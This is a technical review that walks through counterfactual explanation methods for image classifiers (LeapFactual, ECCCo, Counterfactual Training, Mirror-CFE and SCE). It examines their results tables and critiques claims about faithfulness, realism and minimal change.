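Lifting is the backward run with the image's current label, and landing is the forward run with the target label. Lifting maps every class to the same Gaussian cloud, so an image's position there no longer indicates its class, though it can still reflect the handwriting. Suppose the codes of 8s are centred on −1 and those of 6s on 1, with the same spread. An 8 with a code of −0.8 is 0.2 to the right of the 8s' centre. Lifting subtracts that centre, which leaves 0.2, and landing adds the 6s' centre, which gives 1.2. The result is a 6 that is also 0.2 to the right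 of its class's centre.

Lifting and landing together make one leap. A full leap replaces all the class information at once, so an 8 and a 3 in the same handwriting would become the same 6, and a viewer wouldn't learn what separates an 8 in particular from a 6. LeapFactual therefore multiplies the network's output by a step size below 1 and makes many partial leaps, which Cao and colleagues call blending. After each partial leap, the classifier labels the new image. Once it gives the target label, lifting and landing use the same label and step size, so they cancel out and the image stops changing.

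Going further requires a different leap, called injection, in which lifting has a smaller step size than landing. On digits, for instance, injection skipped lifting and landed with a step size of 0.1. Each injection leap adds more of the target class than it removes. In a toy experiment, injection also weakened the residual information, so we should expect some loss of similarity.

LeapFactual needs only the classifier's labels, not its gradients, so Cao and colleagues suggest that it could explain the decisions of human annotators. In their simulation, however, training the flow network took 20,000 labelled images, which is a lot for a person to label.

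### What blending costs

That simulation used computer-generated faces and CLIP, a network that matches images with text, as the stand-in for a person. CLIP had to choose between "face" and "smiling face". The table gives the results for 1,024 faces, with the gains and costs worked out from row to row:

| Blending leaps ($N_b$) | Flip rate | LPIPS | Points gained | LPIPS added | LPIPS per point |
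|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70.6% | 0.149 | | | |
| 10 | 95.7% | 0.171 | 25.1 | 0.022 | 0.0009 |
| 15 | 98.2% | 0.176 | 2.5 | 0.005 | 0.0020 |
| 20 | 99.3% | 0.180 | 1.1 | 0.004 | 0.0036 |

SSIM fell from 0.564 at 5 leaps to 0.538 at 10 and 0.525 at 20. For comparison, randomly paired faces had an average LPIPS of 0.555, so even after 20 leaps the counterfactual images were much closer to their originals than unrelated faces would be.

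Each extra point of flip rate takes about four times as much movement between 15 and 20 leaps as between 5 and 10. Blending stops when the label changes, so the extra movement doesn't come from going deeper into the target class. The later leaps should move only the faces that haven't flipped yet. After 5 leaps these were 29.4% of the total, so an average increase of 0.022 across all the faces means that each of them moved by about 0.07. After 15 leaps only 1.8% were left, and each moved by roughly 0.2, though rounding makes this figure uncertain. That is more than the average counterfactual had moved in total. The table mainly shows how far the faces that are hardest to flip have to move, which an average over all the faces hides.

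### What injection buys

The cost of going past the boundary appears in an experiment on Galaxy10, a set of about 18,000 photographs of galaxies in ten classes. Cao and colleagues trained a weak classifier on 20% of the training images and a strong one on all of them, with test accuracies of about 81% and 85%. They made counterfactual images for the weak classifier and used the strong one as an outside classifier, to approximate the true boundary. The percentages are the shares of images that each classifier assigned to the target class:

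| Injection leaps | Weak classifier | Strong classifier | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | 47.4% | 0.858 | 0.065 |
| 5 | 94.4% | 66.2% | 0.826 | 0.082 |
| 15 | 96.0% | 79.0% | 0.777 | 0.110 |
| 25 | 96.1% | 81.7% | 0.742 | 0.132 |
| 35 | 95.5% | 81.4% | 0.712 | 0.152 |

Without injection, the strong classifier rejected more than half of the images meant to show a new class. The first 5 injection leaps raised its agreement by 19 points and LPIPS by 0.017. The 10 leaps from 15 to 25 raised agreement by less than 3 points and LPIPS by 0.023. The last 10 leaps made the images less similar to the originals without raising agreement. By then agreement had little room to rise because it was already close to the strong classifier's accuracy on real galaxies.

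Cao and colleagues write that injection didn't reduce the weak classifier's accuracy, but accuracy fell by about 4 points after 5 leaps and was still 2 points down after 25. A tipping-point image is barely past the decision boundary, so a small error in a leap may push it back across.

They make a similar claim about a test on handwritten digits, where they compared LeapFactual with simple versions of two older approaches. One optimises a code by gradient descent, and the other uses a generative model trained with the class as an input. Similarity here means how little the digit's stroke thickness, area and other properties changed.

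| Method | Flip rate | Change in area | Change in length | Change in thickness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | 82.8% | 25% | 25% | 17% |
| Class as input | 94.2% | 26% | 30% | 9% |
| LeapFactual, blending only | 98.7% | 17% | 21% | 8% |
| LeapFactual with injection | 99.1% | 23% | 27% | 9% |

LeapFactual with blending alone beat both older approaches on both criteria. Many of the optimised images stopped short of the target class, which Cao and colleagues attribute to vanishing gradients, meaning that the gradients had become too weak to guide the search. Adding injection raised the flip rate by only 0.4 points. They say it did so without compromising similarity, but all six of the properties they measured changed more, the area by more than a third. The classifier was already 96.6% accurate on this task, so injection probably had less of a gap to close between the learned and true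 boundaries.

### Training on the images

If injected images belong to their new class, they should be useful as training data. Cao and colleagues made nine counterfactual images of every galaxy in the weak classifier's training set, one for each of the other classes, and labelled each image with its target class. They then added these images to the training set and retrained the classifier.

Adding all the blended images lowered its test accuracy from 81.1% to 79.7%, and adding a tenth of them lowered it nearly as much. If the strong classifier is right, about half of the labels on these images are wrong, so the drop is unsurprising. With injection, adding a tenth of the images raised accuracy to 81.6%, and adding all of them raised it to 82.4%. A classifier trained on all the real photographs reached 85.3%, so the injected images closed about 30% of the gap.

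The gain is larger than the variation between runs, but someone with only a fifth of the labels might not achieve it. Cao and colleagues chose the injection settings that scored best with the strong classifier, which was trained on all the labels. This leak is small because it affects only a few settings, but it favours the injected images over the blended ones.

### Whether the image describes the classifier or the data

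The main objection to going further also comes from the galaxy results. The weak classifier accepted 98% of the blended images, and the strong one accepted 47%. Many of the images on which they differ probably show the weak classifier's mistakes, which a developer checking that classifier would want to see. Injection removes most of these disagreements by changing the images, but it leaves the classifier unchanged.

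For example, suppose a classifier labels a galaxy "cigar-shaped" whenever it is dim enough. A tipping-point image would show the same round galaxy, only dimmer, and the developer would notice the problem. Injection would also make the galaxy longer, because most galaxies the classifier puts in this class are long. The developer would then see a convincing cigar-shaped galaxy and conclude that the classifier uses shape.

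In Cao and colleagues' method, the flow network learns from the explained classifier's labels, not the true ones. An injected image therefore moves towards what this classifier puts in the target class, including any shortcut that is common there. But the images in that class may also share features that the classifier doesn't use, and injection adds those too.

They defend injection as realistic and useful. They call injected images "reliable" because these stay within the distribution of the data, and they argue that artefacts outside it could mislead users. Images between the learned and true boundaries also reveal features of the class that the classifier has missed, which helps to improve the classifier. They expect the method to help people find shortcuts because it leaves unrelated features mostly unchanged. The retraining experiment supports the claim about improving the classifier.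 They didn't test whether people find shortcuts more easily with injected images, and the dim galaxy example suggests that injection could make this harder.

### Choosing a stopping point

A tipping-point counterfactual is better for someone who wants to know how the classifier behaves. A rejected loan applicant, for example, has to satisfy the bank's model, wherever the true boundary between good and bad borrowers is. Such counterfactuals reveal so much about a model that Dissanayake and Dutta, in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, study how to rebuild the model from them. One is enough for a linear classifier, because the nearest point on the boundary, in L2 distance, gives the boundary's position, and the line back to the original gives its orientation. A convincing counterfactual farther along the same line gives only the orientation. Real networks have curved boundaries,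 so each tipping point reveals only a small part of the boundary, but a company that wants to keep its model secret may still not want to release it.

Convincing counterfactuals are better for teaching people to tell classes apart and for making training images, which need correct labels. They are also useful when the change at the boundary is too slight for a viewer to interpret, as with the cat's ears.

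A developer looking for faults can use both the tipping-point image and the convincing image, provided she knows which is which. If the tipping-point image already looks like the target class, the learned boundary is probably close to the true one in that direction. If only the convincing image looks like the target class, the classifier switches to that class too early, and whatever changed before the tipping point is a clue to why.

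She could also look at the images in between. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) introduces a method called *Counterfactual Attacks*. It moves an image's code step by step in the direction that changes the classifier's output, producing a gradual series of images that ends in the counterfactual. If the flip is marked on the series, a viewer can see which changes came before it and which came after, and nobody has to choose a stopping point in advance.

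## Faithfulness to what the classifier has learned

The galaxy images that LeapFactual pushed deep into the target class could look realistic and still mislead a developer about the classifier if they lack faithfulness. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of the formulas that papers use for properties of explanations, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) define faithfulness as an explanation's ability to capture how the model makes its decisions. They treat "fidelity" as a synonym.

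For a heatmap, the usual test is to change the pixels it marks as important and watch the classifier's output. Let $S$ be the set of marked pixels and $x_0$ a baseline image, such as plain grey. One version of the test keeps the marked pixels and resets all the others:

$$x_S^{(i)} = \begin{cases} x^{(i)} & \text{if pixel } i \text{ is in } S,\\ x_0^{(i)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the heatmap is faithful, the output for $x_S$ should stay close to the output for the original. The opposite version resets the marked pixels and keeps the rest, which should make the output drop. Suppose a classifier gives a face a probability of 0.90 for "smiling", and the heatmap marks the mouth. If greying out the mouth lowers the probability to 0.35, while greying out an equally large patch of forehead lowers it only to 0.88, the heatmap has passed. (The test isn't perfect, because the classifier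 may also react to the grey patch itself, which looks like nothing in its training images.)

A counterfactual image passes this kind of test automatically. As an explanation, it amounts to the statement that the classifier gives this image the target label, which anyone can confirm by running the classifier. But many different counterfactual images get the target label, and the label doesn't show which of them best reflects what the classifier has learned.

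### Fidelity and faithfulness

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (AAAI proceedings, March 2024) distinguishes fidelity from faithfulness. Fidelity is how well an explanation reproduces the classifier's predictions, so every counterfactual image that flips the classifier's prediction has full fidelity. Faithfulness is how consistent the image is with what the classifier has learned about the data.

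The researchers illustrate the difference with a simple network that classifies more than 90% of MNIST digits correctly. They used three methods to change an image of a 9 so that the network would classify it as a 7. The method of Wachter and colleagues produced an image almost indistinguishable from the 9. A method by Schut and colleagues, which repeatedly changes the most influential pixels, produced something like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches the codes of an autoencoder, produced a much more convincing 7. The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7, so all three have full fidelity. The REVISE image looks best, but it also depends on the autoencoder, so it may show what the autoencoder has learned about sevens rather than what the classifier has learned.

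Formally, a counterfactual image $x'$ for the target class $y'$ is realistic if it could have come from $p(x \mid y')$, the distribution of real images of that class. It is faithful if it could have come from $p_\theta(x \mid y')$, the distribution of images that the classifier, with weights $\theta$, associates with that class.

### Sampling what the classifier associates with a class

A classifier computes the probability of a class given an image, whereas the definition needs the probability of an image given a class. The paper obtains it from the logits, the numbers (one per class) that the network produces just before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. It defines the energy of an image as the negative logit of the target class, and counts images with low energy as probable:

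$$E_\theta(x \mid y') = -\text{logit}_{y'}(x), \qquad p_\theta(x \mid y') \propto e^{-E_\theta(x \mid y')}.$$

To draw samples from this distribution, a program starts from random pixels and repeats the step

$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\nabla_x E_\theta(x_j \mid y') + \epsilon\, r_j,$$

where $r_j$ is fresh random noise and $\epsilon$ sets the step size. (The paper prints the energy itself where its gradient belongs.) Each step raises the target logit and adds some noise, which keeps the samples varied. For the tests on images, the program took 500 steps per sample and drew ten samples for each counterfactual image. The measure of unfaithfulness is the average distance to these $n$ samples $\hat{x}_i$:

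$$\text{unfaithfulness}(x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(x', \hat{x}_i).$$

The paper's measure of implausibility replaces the samples with real images of the target class. Kareem and colleagues adapted this measure for their comparison. For images, the distance $d$ is a structural dissimilarity inspired by SSIM.

Average distance is a rough guide to whether an image belongs to a distribution. Suppose a classifier associates two kinds of image with "7", and they lie at 0 and 10 on a line. A perfect copy of either kind has an average distance of 5 from the two, and so does an image at 5 that resembles neither.

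The samples are also less varied than the formula would make them. The researchers set the step size and the noise separately, which is common practice. Under the formula, their step size requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, but they used 0.01. With so little noise, the sampler mostly climbs to images with very high logits, so the samples probably show extreme cases more than typical ones.

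A deeper difficulty is that adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy but leaves all the class probabilities unchanged. With two classes, logits of 3 and 1 give the first class a probability of 0.88, and so do logits of 13 and 11. But the energy is 10 lower in the second case, which makes that image about 22,000 times as probable under $p_\theta$. Ordinary training depends only on the class probabilities, so it does not directly constrain the amount added to every logit. Two classifiers that give every image the same class probabilities could therefore associate quite different images with the same class, and an explanation faithful to one could be unfaithful to the other.

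Joint energy models (JEMs) avoid much of this problem. Their training also lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of generated ones, so the level of the logits carries information about which images are realistic.

### The terms of the ECCCo objective

The method is called ECCCo, after the initials of Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals. It minimises

$$L_{\text{clf}}(x') + \lambda_1\, d(x, x') + \lambda_2\, E_\theta(x' \mid y') + \lambda_3\, \Omega(x').$$

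The first two terms are the usual ones for effectiveness and similarity. The third lowers the energy of the counterfactual image, which should bring it closer to what the classifier associates with the target class. The search needs no samples to do this because the energy is a logit, and the program can compute its gradient directly.

The last term penalises uncertainty, measured using conformal prediction. This technique lists every label the classifier can't reasonably rule out. For each image in a labelled calibration set, a program computes 1 minus the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. It then finds a threshold that all but a chosen share of these values stay below. If the threshold is 0.8, any label with a probability of at least 0.2 goes on the list. An image with 0.5 for "7" and 0.4 for "9" gets two labels, while one with 0.95 for "7" gets one. $\Omega$ is a smooth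 version of the list's length, so gradient descent can reduce it.

A variant called ECCCo+ uses principal component analysis to find the main patterns of variation in the training images, then searches only among combinations of those patterns.

All the methods in the tests ran until their gradients had nearly vanished, instead of stopping at a fixed probability. This keeps differences in stopping rules from distorting the comparison.

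### A small gain in faithfulness on images

The table gives the MNIST results for a network with one hidden layer. Unfaithfulness and implausibility are averages over the successful images, while the L1 distance covers every attempt.

| Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility | L1 distance | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 0.243 | 0.420 | 131 | 100% |
| ECCCo+ | 0.246 | 0.306 | 176 | 100% |
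| REVISE | 0.248 | 0.301 | 224 | 86% |
| Schut | 0.247 | 0.303 | 8 | 4% |
| Wachter | 0.247 | 0.344 | 40 | 100% |

ECCCo is the most faithful method, but it beats Wachter's method by less than 2%, and its images are 22% less realistic and more than three times as far from the originals. On LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, ECCCo, ECCCo+ and REVISE all score 0.248 and Wachter's method scores 0.249. The ECCCo researchers call the evidence for their method's faithfulness strong. The differences are consistent from run to run, but on images they may be too small to matter to a viewer.

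The measure itself may be part of the reason. An earlier version of the method, which the researchers discarded, directly penalised the distance to the samples. It scored 0.10 for all five classifiers on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small pictures of clothing. Yet on the simple MNIST network, its images had an L1 distance of 41 from the originals, about the same as Wachter's. Since the score can fall by more than half with hardly any extra change to the image, a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a person would see what the classifier has learned.

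The row for Schut's method also needs caution, because its realism score is based only on the 4% of attempts that succeeded. On LeNet-5, the method had the best realism score of all, but that score was based on only about 1% of attempts.

On Fashion-MNIST, ECCCo flipped the simple network's prediction in 99% of attempts, Wachter's method in 42% and REVISE in 15%. Some of this gap may come from the settings, because all the methods that use gradient descent had the same step size, and the researchers mention that REVISE produced better images with larger steps.

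### When the classifier has learned something unrealistic

The linear classifier from the first worked example shows how far faithfulness and realism can diverge. If we treat its score as the logit of the target class, every unit of movement in the direction of the weight vector lowers the energy by 1, wherever the image is, and the energy doesn't level off near real images. The most probable image of the target class therefore has every pixel fully white or fully black, depending on the sign of its weight. If the signs are scattered, this image looks like television static, even if the classifier is accurate on real photographs. A faithful counterfactual image would also look like static, so a realistic one would be unfaithful to this classifier.

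The researchers think static is the right output here, because a convincing picture from REVISE would give users unwarranted confidence in the classifier. They conclude that ECCCo produces realistic counterfactuals if, and only if, the classifier has learned realistic features.

Their results on tables of Californian housing data fit this claim. For a group of ordinary networks, ECCCo had lower unfaithfulness than Wachter's method (3.69 versus 4.04) but higher implausibility (1.94 versus 1.13). For a group of JEMs, ECCCo had both lower unfaithfulness (1.40 versus 1.71) and lower implausibility (0.69 versus 0.99).

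The image results don't support the claim. If it held for images, ECCCo's images should be more realistic for a JEM than for an ordinary network. On MNIST, their implausibility was 0.46 for the JEM, 0.42 for the simple network and 0.39 for LeNet-5, the reverse of the expected order. The JEM was only 84% accurate, against 95% and 98% for the other two, so it may not have learned realistic digits either. The distance measure may also penalise a good digit whose strokes are in a different place from those in the comparison images.

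ECCCo+ produced nearly the most realistic digits in the MNIST table, but it lost most of the small gain in faithfulness. The patterns it searches come from the training images, not from the classifier. The objection to REVISE therefore also applies to ECCCo+, but less strongly, because these patterns impose much less than a trained autoencoder does.

### Changing the classifier instead of the explanation

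Later work took the claim as a reason to improve the classifier. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, a paper that shares three of its authors with the ECCCo paper, generate counterfactuals while the classifier is still learning. They dropped the conformal term, because the energy term had accounted for most of the faithfulness. (On the housing data with ordinary networks, removing the conformal term had changed unfaithfulness only from 3.69 to 3.70, while removing the energy term had raised it to 4.03.)

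Their training adds two main penalties to the usual classification loss. The first is

$$E_\theta(x^+ \mid y') - E_\theta(x' \mid y'),$$

where $x^+$ is a real example of the target class and $x'$ is a finished counterfactual. Reducing it lowers the energy of the real example and raises that of the counterfactual. As the counterfactuals come to resemble real examples, the two effects cancel out. The second penalty uses unfinished counterfactuals from early in the search, when no feature has changed by more than a small amount. The classifier learns to give these the original label, as in ordinary training against adversarial examples.

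Across nine datasets, the average distance between faithful counterfactuals and real examples of the target class fell by 16%. Results were mixed on MNIST, the only image dataset. The distance fell by 6%, and the sample images look more like digits than those of an ordinary network. A second measure, which compares the whole set of counterfactuals with the whole set of real digits, was 70% worse, but this result is inconclusive because its uncertainty is more than 200 percentage points.

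Altmeyer and colleagues also tried to make the classifier rely less on features that a person can't change, which for MNIST meant the top and bottom five rows of pixels. The classifier's sensitivity to these rows halved, but counterfactuals that didn't change them had to be 35% farther from the originals. The method can help someone who is about to train a classifier, but it can't explain one already in use, because retraining produces a different classifier.

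### Mirror-CFE and the reflection of a feature vector

*Looking in the mirror*, from September 2025, interprets faithfulness differently. It argues that a classifier learns both a way of turning images into features and a set of boundaries between classes, and that a faithful counterfactual should correspond to both. Its method, Mirror-CFE, first finds a point for the counterfactual in the classifier's feature space, then generates an image for that point.

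Most of the network serves as an encoder $F$, which turns an image into a list of features $z$. The last layer is linear and gives each class a weight vector and a constant. For an original class $s$ and a target class $t$, let $w$ be the difference between their weight vectors and $b$ the difference between their constants. The margin

$$m(z) = w^\top z + b$$

is positive when the target class has the higher score, and the boundary where it equals zero is the "mirror". Starting from the original's features $z_s$, the method moves straight towards the mirror and through it:

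$$z_k = z_s - 2k\,\frac{m(z_s)}{\lVert w \rVert}\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

The step factor $k$ runs from 0 to 1. Inserting $z_k$ into the margin gives $m(z_k) = (1-2k)\,m(z_s)$. An original with a margin of −2 therefore moves as follows, with the probability computed for these two classes alone:

| $k$ | Margin | Target probability | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0.12 | original |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | on the mirror |
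| 0.75 | 1 | 0.73 | past the mirror |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | reflection |

The printed formula divides by $\lVert w \rVert$ only once. The paper describes $k=0.5$ as the point on the mirror, which requires a second division unless $w$ has length 1. With a length of 3, the printed formula gives a margin of 4 at $k=0.5$ instead of 0. With a length of 0.5, even $k=1$ only reaches the mirror.

The reflection swaps the probabilities of the two classes, so how far it goes past the boundary depends on the original. If the original is uncertain, with a margin of −0.2, its reflection has a margin of 0.2, which corresponds to a target probability of only 0.55. For such an image, even the full reflection is close to a tipping-point counterfactual.

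The method draws images for many values of $k$ to produce an animation from the original to the reflection. Images with $k$ below 0.5 should keep the original label, and the viewer can watch what changes before and after the label flips. With more than two classes, a third class may have the highest score at the reflection, so a further search adjusts the point until only the scores of the original and target classes have swapped.

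### From a proximity loss to a triangulation loss

Mirror-CFE trains a generator $G$ to turn feature vectors into images, while the classifier stays fixed. The losses train the generator so that the image made from $z_k$ should receive the class probabilities intended for $z_k$, and should return $z_k$ when put back through the encoder. The generator is also trained to rebuild real images from their features, and a discriminator penalises images that look artificial.

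The researchers first added an ordinary proximity loss, the L1 distance between the original and the counterfactual image. The generator then learned to produce adversarial examples by copying the original and adding noise too faint for people to see. The losses rewarded this because copying keeps the proximity loss near zero and satisfies the discriminator, while the noise is enough to produce the intended features and probabilities in the classifier.

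The triangulation loss asks for a particular amount of change, where the proximity loss asks for as little as possible. It takes a real image $x_t$ of the target class, with features $z_t$, and compares distances in pixels with distances in features:

$$\frac{\lVert x_k - x_t \rVert_1}{\lVert x_s - x_k \rVert_1} \approx \frac{\lVert z_k - z_t \rVert_2}{\lVert z_s - z_k \rVert_2} = \beta,$$

where $x_s$ is the original and $x_k$ the drawn image. The loss is zero as long as

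$$(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\lVert x_k - x_t \rVert_1}{\beta} \;\le\; \lVert x_s - x_k \rVert_1 \;\le\; (1+\alpha)\,\frac{\lVert x_k - x_t \rVert_1}{\beta},$$

and grows with the size of any violation. The main experiments use a tolerance $\alpha$ of 0.2. For images that should keep the original label, the loss uses real images of the original class instead.

Suppose the intended features are twice as far from the target example as from the original, so $\beta$ is 2, and the two real images are 40 apart in pixels. An adversarial copy lies 1 from the original and about 40 from the target example. The lower limit is $0.8 \times 40/2 = 16$, so the copy falls short by 15 and its penalty is 15. An image 15 from the original and 30 from the target example has a ratio of exactly 2, so its penalty is zero.

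This loss rules out faint noise, but it doesn't require the change to be meaningful. Strong noise or an irrelevant change of background could also put the image at the right distances, and only the other losses discourage such changes. The loss also assumes that pixel distances should follow feature distances, which is doubtful for an encoder trained to ignore some large pixel changes and respond to some small ones.

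### Flip rates and distances on four datasets

The tests covered pairs of digits, pairs of garments, two kinds of blood cell and faces with closed or slightly open mouths. "First flip" is the first image on the path that the classifier assigns to the target class. C3LT, the competitor the researchers rate highest, transforms the codes of a pretrained generator. The table gives each flip rate followed by the L1 distance.

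| Dataset | First flip | Reflection ($k=1$) | C3LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100%, 0.16 | 100%, 0.26 | 100%, 0.17 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99%, 0.12 | 99%, 0.25 | 100%, 0.32 |
| Blood-MNIST | 99%, 0.05 | 99%, 0.14 | 99%, 0.16 |
| CelebA-HQ | 94%, 0.08 | 94%, 0.08 | 100%, 0.21 |

At the first flip, Mirror-CFE's images are closer to the originals than C3LT's on all four datasets, though only slightly on MNIST. Part of this advantage comes from stopping as soon as the label changes. Mirror-CFE's full reflections, which go further into the target class, are less similar to the originals than C3LT's images on MNIST but more similar on the other three datasets.

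The flip rate on faces also depends on the generator. The reflected feature vector is on the target side of the boundary by construction, so the last layer would always assign it to the target class. If the classifier rejects 6% of the images, the generator has failed to reproduce the features accurately enough in those images.

To detect adversarial images, the researchers blur each counterfactual image slightly, which should remove faint noise, and run the classifier again. On MNIST, 99% of Mirror-CFE's images keep the target label after blurring, compared with 79% of C3LT's. But the test misses images that the researchers call adversarial. In their examples, the first flips for blood cells and most garments are adversarial, yet 99% of the first flips on both datasets keep the target label after blurring. So do 99% of the blood cell images from PGD, a method designed to produce adversarial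 images.

The ablation of the triangulation loss, on Fashion-MNIST, doesn't make a strong case for it:

| Setting | L1, $k<1$ | Flip rate | After blur | L1, $k=1$ | Flip rate | After blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the loss, α = 0 | 0.126 | 99.1% | 98.9% | 0.185 | 90.5% | 95.5% |
| With the loss, α = 0.2 | 0.127 | 98.9% | 99.0% | 0.251 | 94.9% | 96.0% |
| Without the loss | 0.115 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.248 | 97.1% | 92.1% |

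(The main results give 99% for the reflection with α at 0.2, where this table has 94.9%. The other figures match, so one of the two is probably a mistake.)

For images short of the full reflection, leaving the loss out gave slightly better results on every measure. At the reflection, leaving it out raised the flip rate but lowered the share that survived blurring by 4 points, which is the only sign here that the loss prevents adversarial images. Simply removing the old proximity loss may have solved most of the problem, but the table has no row for that loss to compare against. Requiring the exact ratio (α = 0) kept the reflections closer to the originals but lowered the flip rate by about 4 points compared with α = 0.2.

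### What the generator contributes

Mirror-CFE takes its encoder, boundary and path between classes from the classifier, which it never changes, so the researchers conclude that its explanations are faithful. They offer two measurements, which compare the features and probabilities intended for $z_k$ with those the classifier computes from the drawn image. The average difference in probability is between 0.014 and 0.024 on the three datasets for which they report it.

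This shows that the classifier responds to the drawn image as planned, which is a demanding form of fidelity, but it doesn't show that the visible changes caused the response. An adversarial copy of the original can pass both measurements, and the generator trained with the proximity loss produced such copies.

The path also does not fully determine the image. The ResNet-50 network in these tests reduces the 150,528 values of a face photograph to 2,048 features, so many images share the same feature vector. The generator produces one of them, guided by its training images and the discriminator. Suppose a classifier distinguishes T-shirts from pullovers by their sleeves alone, and its features contain nothing about collars. Moving the features towards "pullover" determines the sleeves but not the collar. If most pullovers in the training data have high collars, the generator may well add one,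 and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the collar matters to the classifier.

On larger images, the generator depends on more than $z_k$. Pictures drawn from the features alone were blurred, so the researchers also gave the generator features from earlier layers of the classifier, computed on the original image. A trained module edits these features, and a mask limits the edits to regions that matter for either class, with the permitted area growing as $k$ increases. On faces, the ablation shows how much these parts contribute:

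| Version | Flip rate | L1 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier features, no editing | 3% | 0.07 | 4.2 |
| Editing without the mask | 78% | 0.14 | 40.1 |
| Editing with the mask | 94% | 0.08 | 9.0 |

All three versions target the same point in the classifier's feature space, yet their flip rates range from 3% to 94%. The trained modules and the mask therefore strongly influence the finished picture. The mask improves both effectiveness and similarity here, but, like the masks for diffusion models, it hides any part of the classifier's response that lies outside the chosen regions.

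Using the classifier's own features therefore doesn't guarantee faithfulness when a separate generator draws the image, but it does make the intended change precise enough to check. A developer could apply the test for heatmaps by restoring the original pixels in one part of the counterfactual image at a time. If restoring the short sleeves returns the label to "T-shirt", the sleeves mattered to the classifier. If restoring the old collar doesn't change the probability of "pullover", the new collar was probably the generator's addition.

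## Whether the smallest change explains best

Mirror-CFE dropped its proximity loss because it rewarded faint noise. In June 2025, Bender and colleagues objected to minimal change as a goal, arguing that methods for counterfactual images focus too narrowly on image quality and small changes. They distinguish explaining a classifier from editing a picture, and would rather have a crude image that clearly shows which features the classifier uses than a beautiful one that doesn't.

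For the face on the boundary between "smiling" and "serious", they prefer a clear change to the mouth over a faint mixture of pixels. The linear classifier from the discussion of masks, with weights of total length 0.6 on the mouth and 0.8 on the background, illustrates how much larger that change has to be. If the face has a score of −0.1, the nearest counterfactual image is 0.1 units away and changes the background more than the mouth. An edit confined to the mouth has to move the image 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17 units, which is two-thirds farther.

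Yet nobody would see that edit either, because it changes each of the mouth's roughly 7,500 pixel values by only half a brightness level. The edit in their example should therefore change a single feature, and change it by more than the flip requires, as a convincing counterfactual does.

### Fidelity, understandability and sufficiency

Bender and colleagues take their criteria from Swartout and Moore's 1993 list of what a good explanation of an expert system (a program that reasons from stored expert knowledge) should provide.

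Fidelity requires the explanation to describe what the classifier does. For a counterfactual image, the change has to be plausible in practice, and the classifier has to respond strongly to it. This definition is stricter than the ECCCo paper's, under which any image that flips the classifier's decision has fidelity. Realism alone doesn't guarantee fidelity in the stricter sense, because the classifier's output also has small, accidental bumps among realistic images. A search for the smallest change can exploit one of these bumps and return a realistic image that is weak evidence of how the classifier generally behaves.

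Understandability requires that only a few features change, where a feature is something a person could name, such as hair colour.

To be sufficient, an explanation must give enough information to act on, so each original image needs several different counterfactuals. In one example, a classifier's output changes from "blond" to "not blond" when the hair gets darker, and also when the face gains a beard. A developer who saw only the image with darker hair wouldn't learn that the beard matters.

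### How SCE searches

Their method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), has a mechanism for each of these requirements. It first trains a copy $\hat f$ to reproduce the outputs of the explained classifier $f$. The training images include adversarial examples and blends of two images, and the copy uses smoother activation functions. Together, these steps should make the copy's output smoother than the original's.

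For an invented example of why this helps, suppose that the score along some direction is

$$s(t) = t - 2 + 0.5\sin(20t).$$

The trend rises steadily and reaches zero at 2 units, but a ripple lies on top of it. A search that follows the slope in small steps stops at the top of the first ripple, after less than 0.1 units, with a score of −1.4. Averaging the slope over one ripple leaves only the trend, so the search can continue.

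Each step of the search follows the copy's gradient through a diffusion model:

$$z \leftarrow z - \gamma\,\nabla(\hat f \circ D)(z + \varepsilon),$$

where $z$ is the current image, $D$ the repeated denoising, $\varepsilon$ noise and $\gamma$ the step size. The diffusion model suppresses the part of the gradient that would lead away from realistic images. (The sign is negative because the paper gives the original image a positive score and tries to lower it.)

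SCE then makes the change sparse. An L1 penalty discourages changes to many pixels, and an inpainting step restores the original pixels in selected regions. SCE inpaints after every step, so the edit stays sparse throughout the search. ACE inpaints only once, after its search, which can spoil other properties of the finished image.

A lock makes each new counterfactual image differ from the earlier ones. Suppose the classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background, and the first counterfactual removes the bow tie. The lock keeps the bow tie in place during the second search, and the sparsity step favours removing only the hat or only the background. In the experiments, SCE produced one or two counterfactual images per original. Finally, it groups similar changes from the whole dataset and shows the groups with the largest changes first.

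### Whether the copy still explains the original

The search follows the copy's gradient but stops only when the original classifier's score passes a threshold, so SCE never returns an image that changes only the copy's prediction. The copy is also trained on the original's outputs rather than on true labels, so it should inherit the original's shortcuts. The robust classifier that Väth and colleagues used for cone projection had no such connection to the classifiers they explained.

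The copy affects which flips the search can find. If the original relies on a fine texture that the smoothing removes, SCE will tend to miss it. Bender and colleagues accept this because they want to show the classifier's broad variation and regard fine local variation as unrepresentative. But Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples are caused by predictive patterns that are barely visible. If so, some of the fine variation comes from patterns the classifier has learned.

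Stopping on the original's score also lets the ripples affect the result again. In the invented example, the score first turns positive at about 1.6 units, where the trend is still at −0.4, and turns negative again slightly farther on. Smoothing gave the search a good direction, but the final image can still flip because of a ripple. A stricter threshold would reduce this risk.

### The comparison with ACE, DiME and FastDiME

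Bender and colleagues compared SCE with ACE, DiME and FastDiME, a faster version of DiME. The tasks included recognizing smiles and blond hair in CelebA, and a version of the smile task with a copyright tag that appears more often on one class. They also used Square, a synthetic dataset in which the label depends on the brightness of a small square, but the background's brightness usually matches the label too. Camelyon17 contains pieces of tissue slides, and in the subset they used, all the malignant samples came from one hospital.

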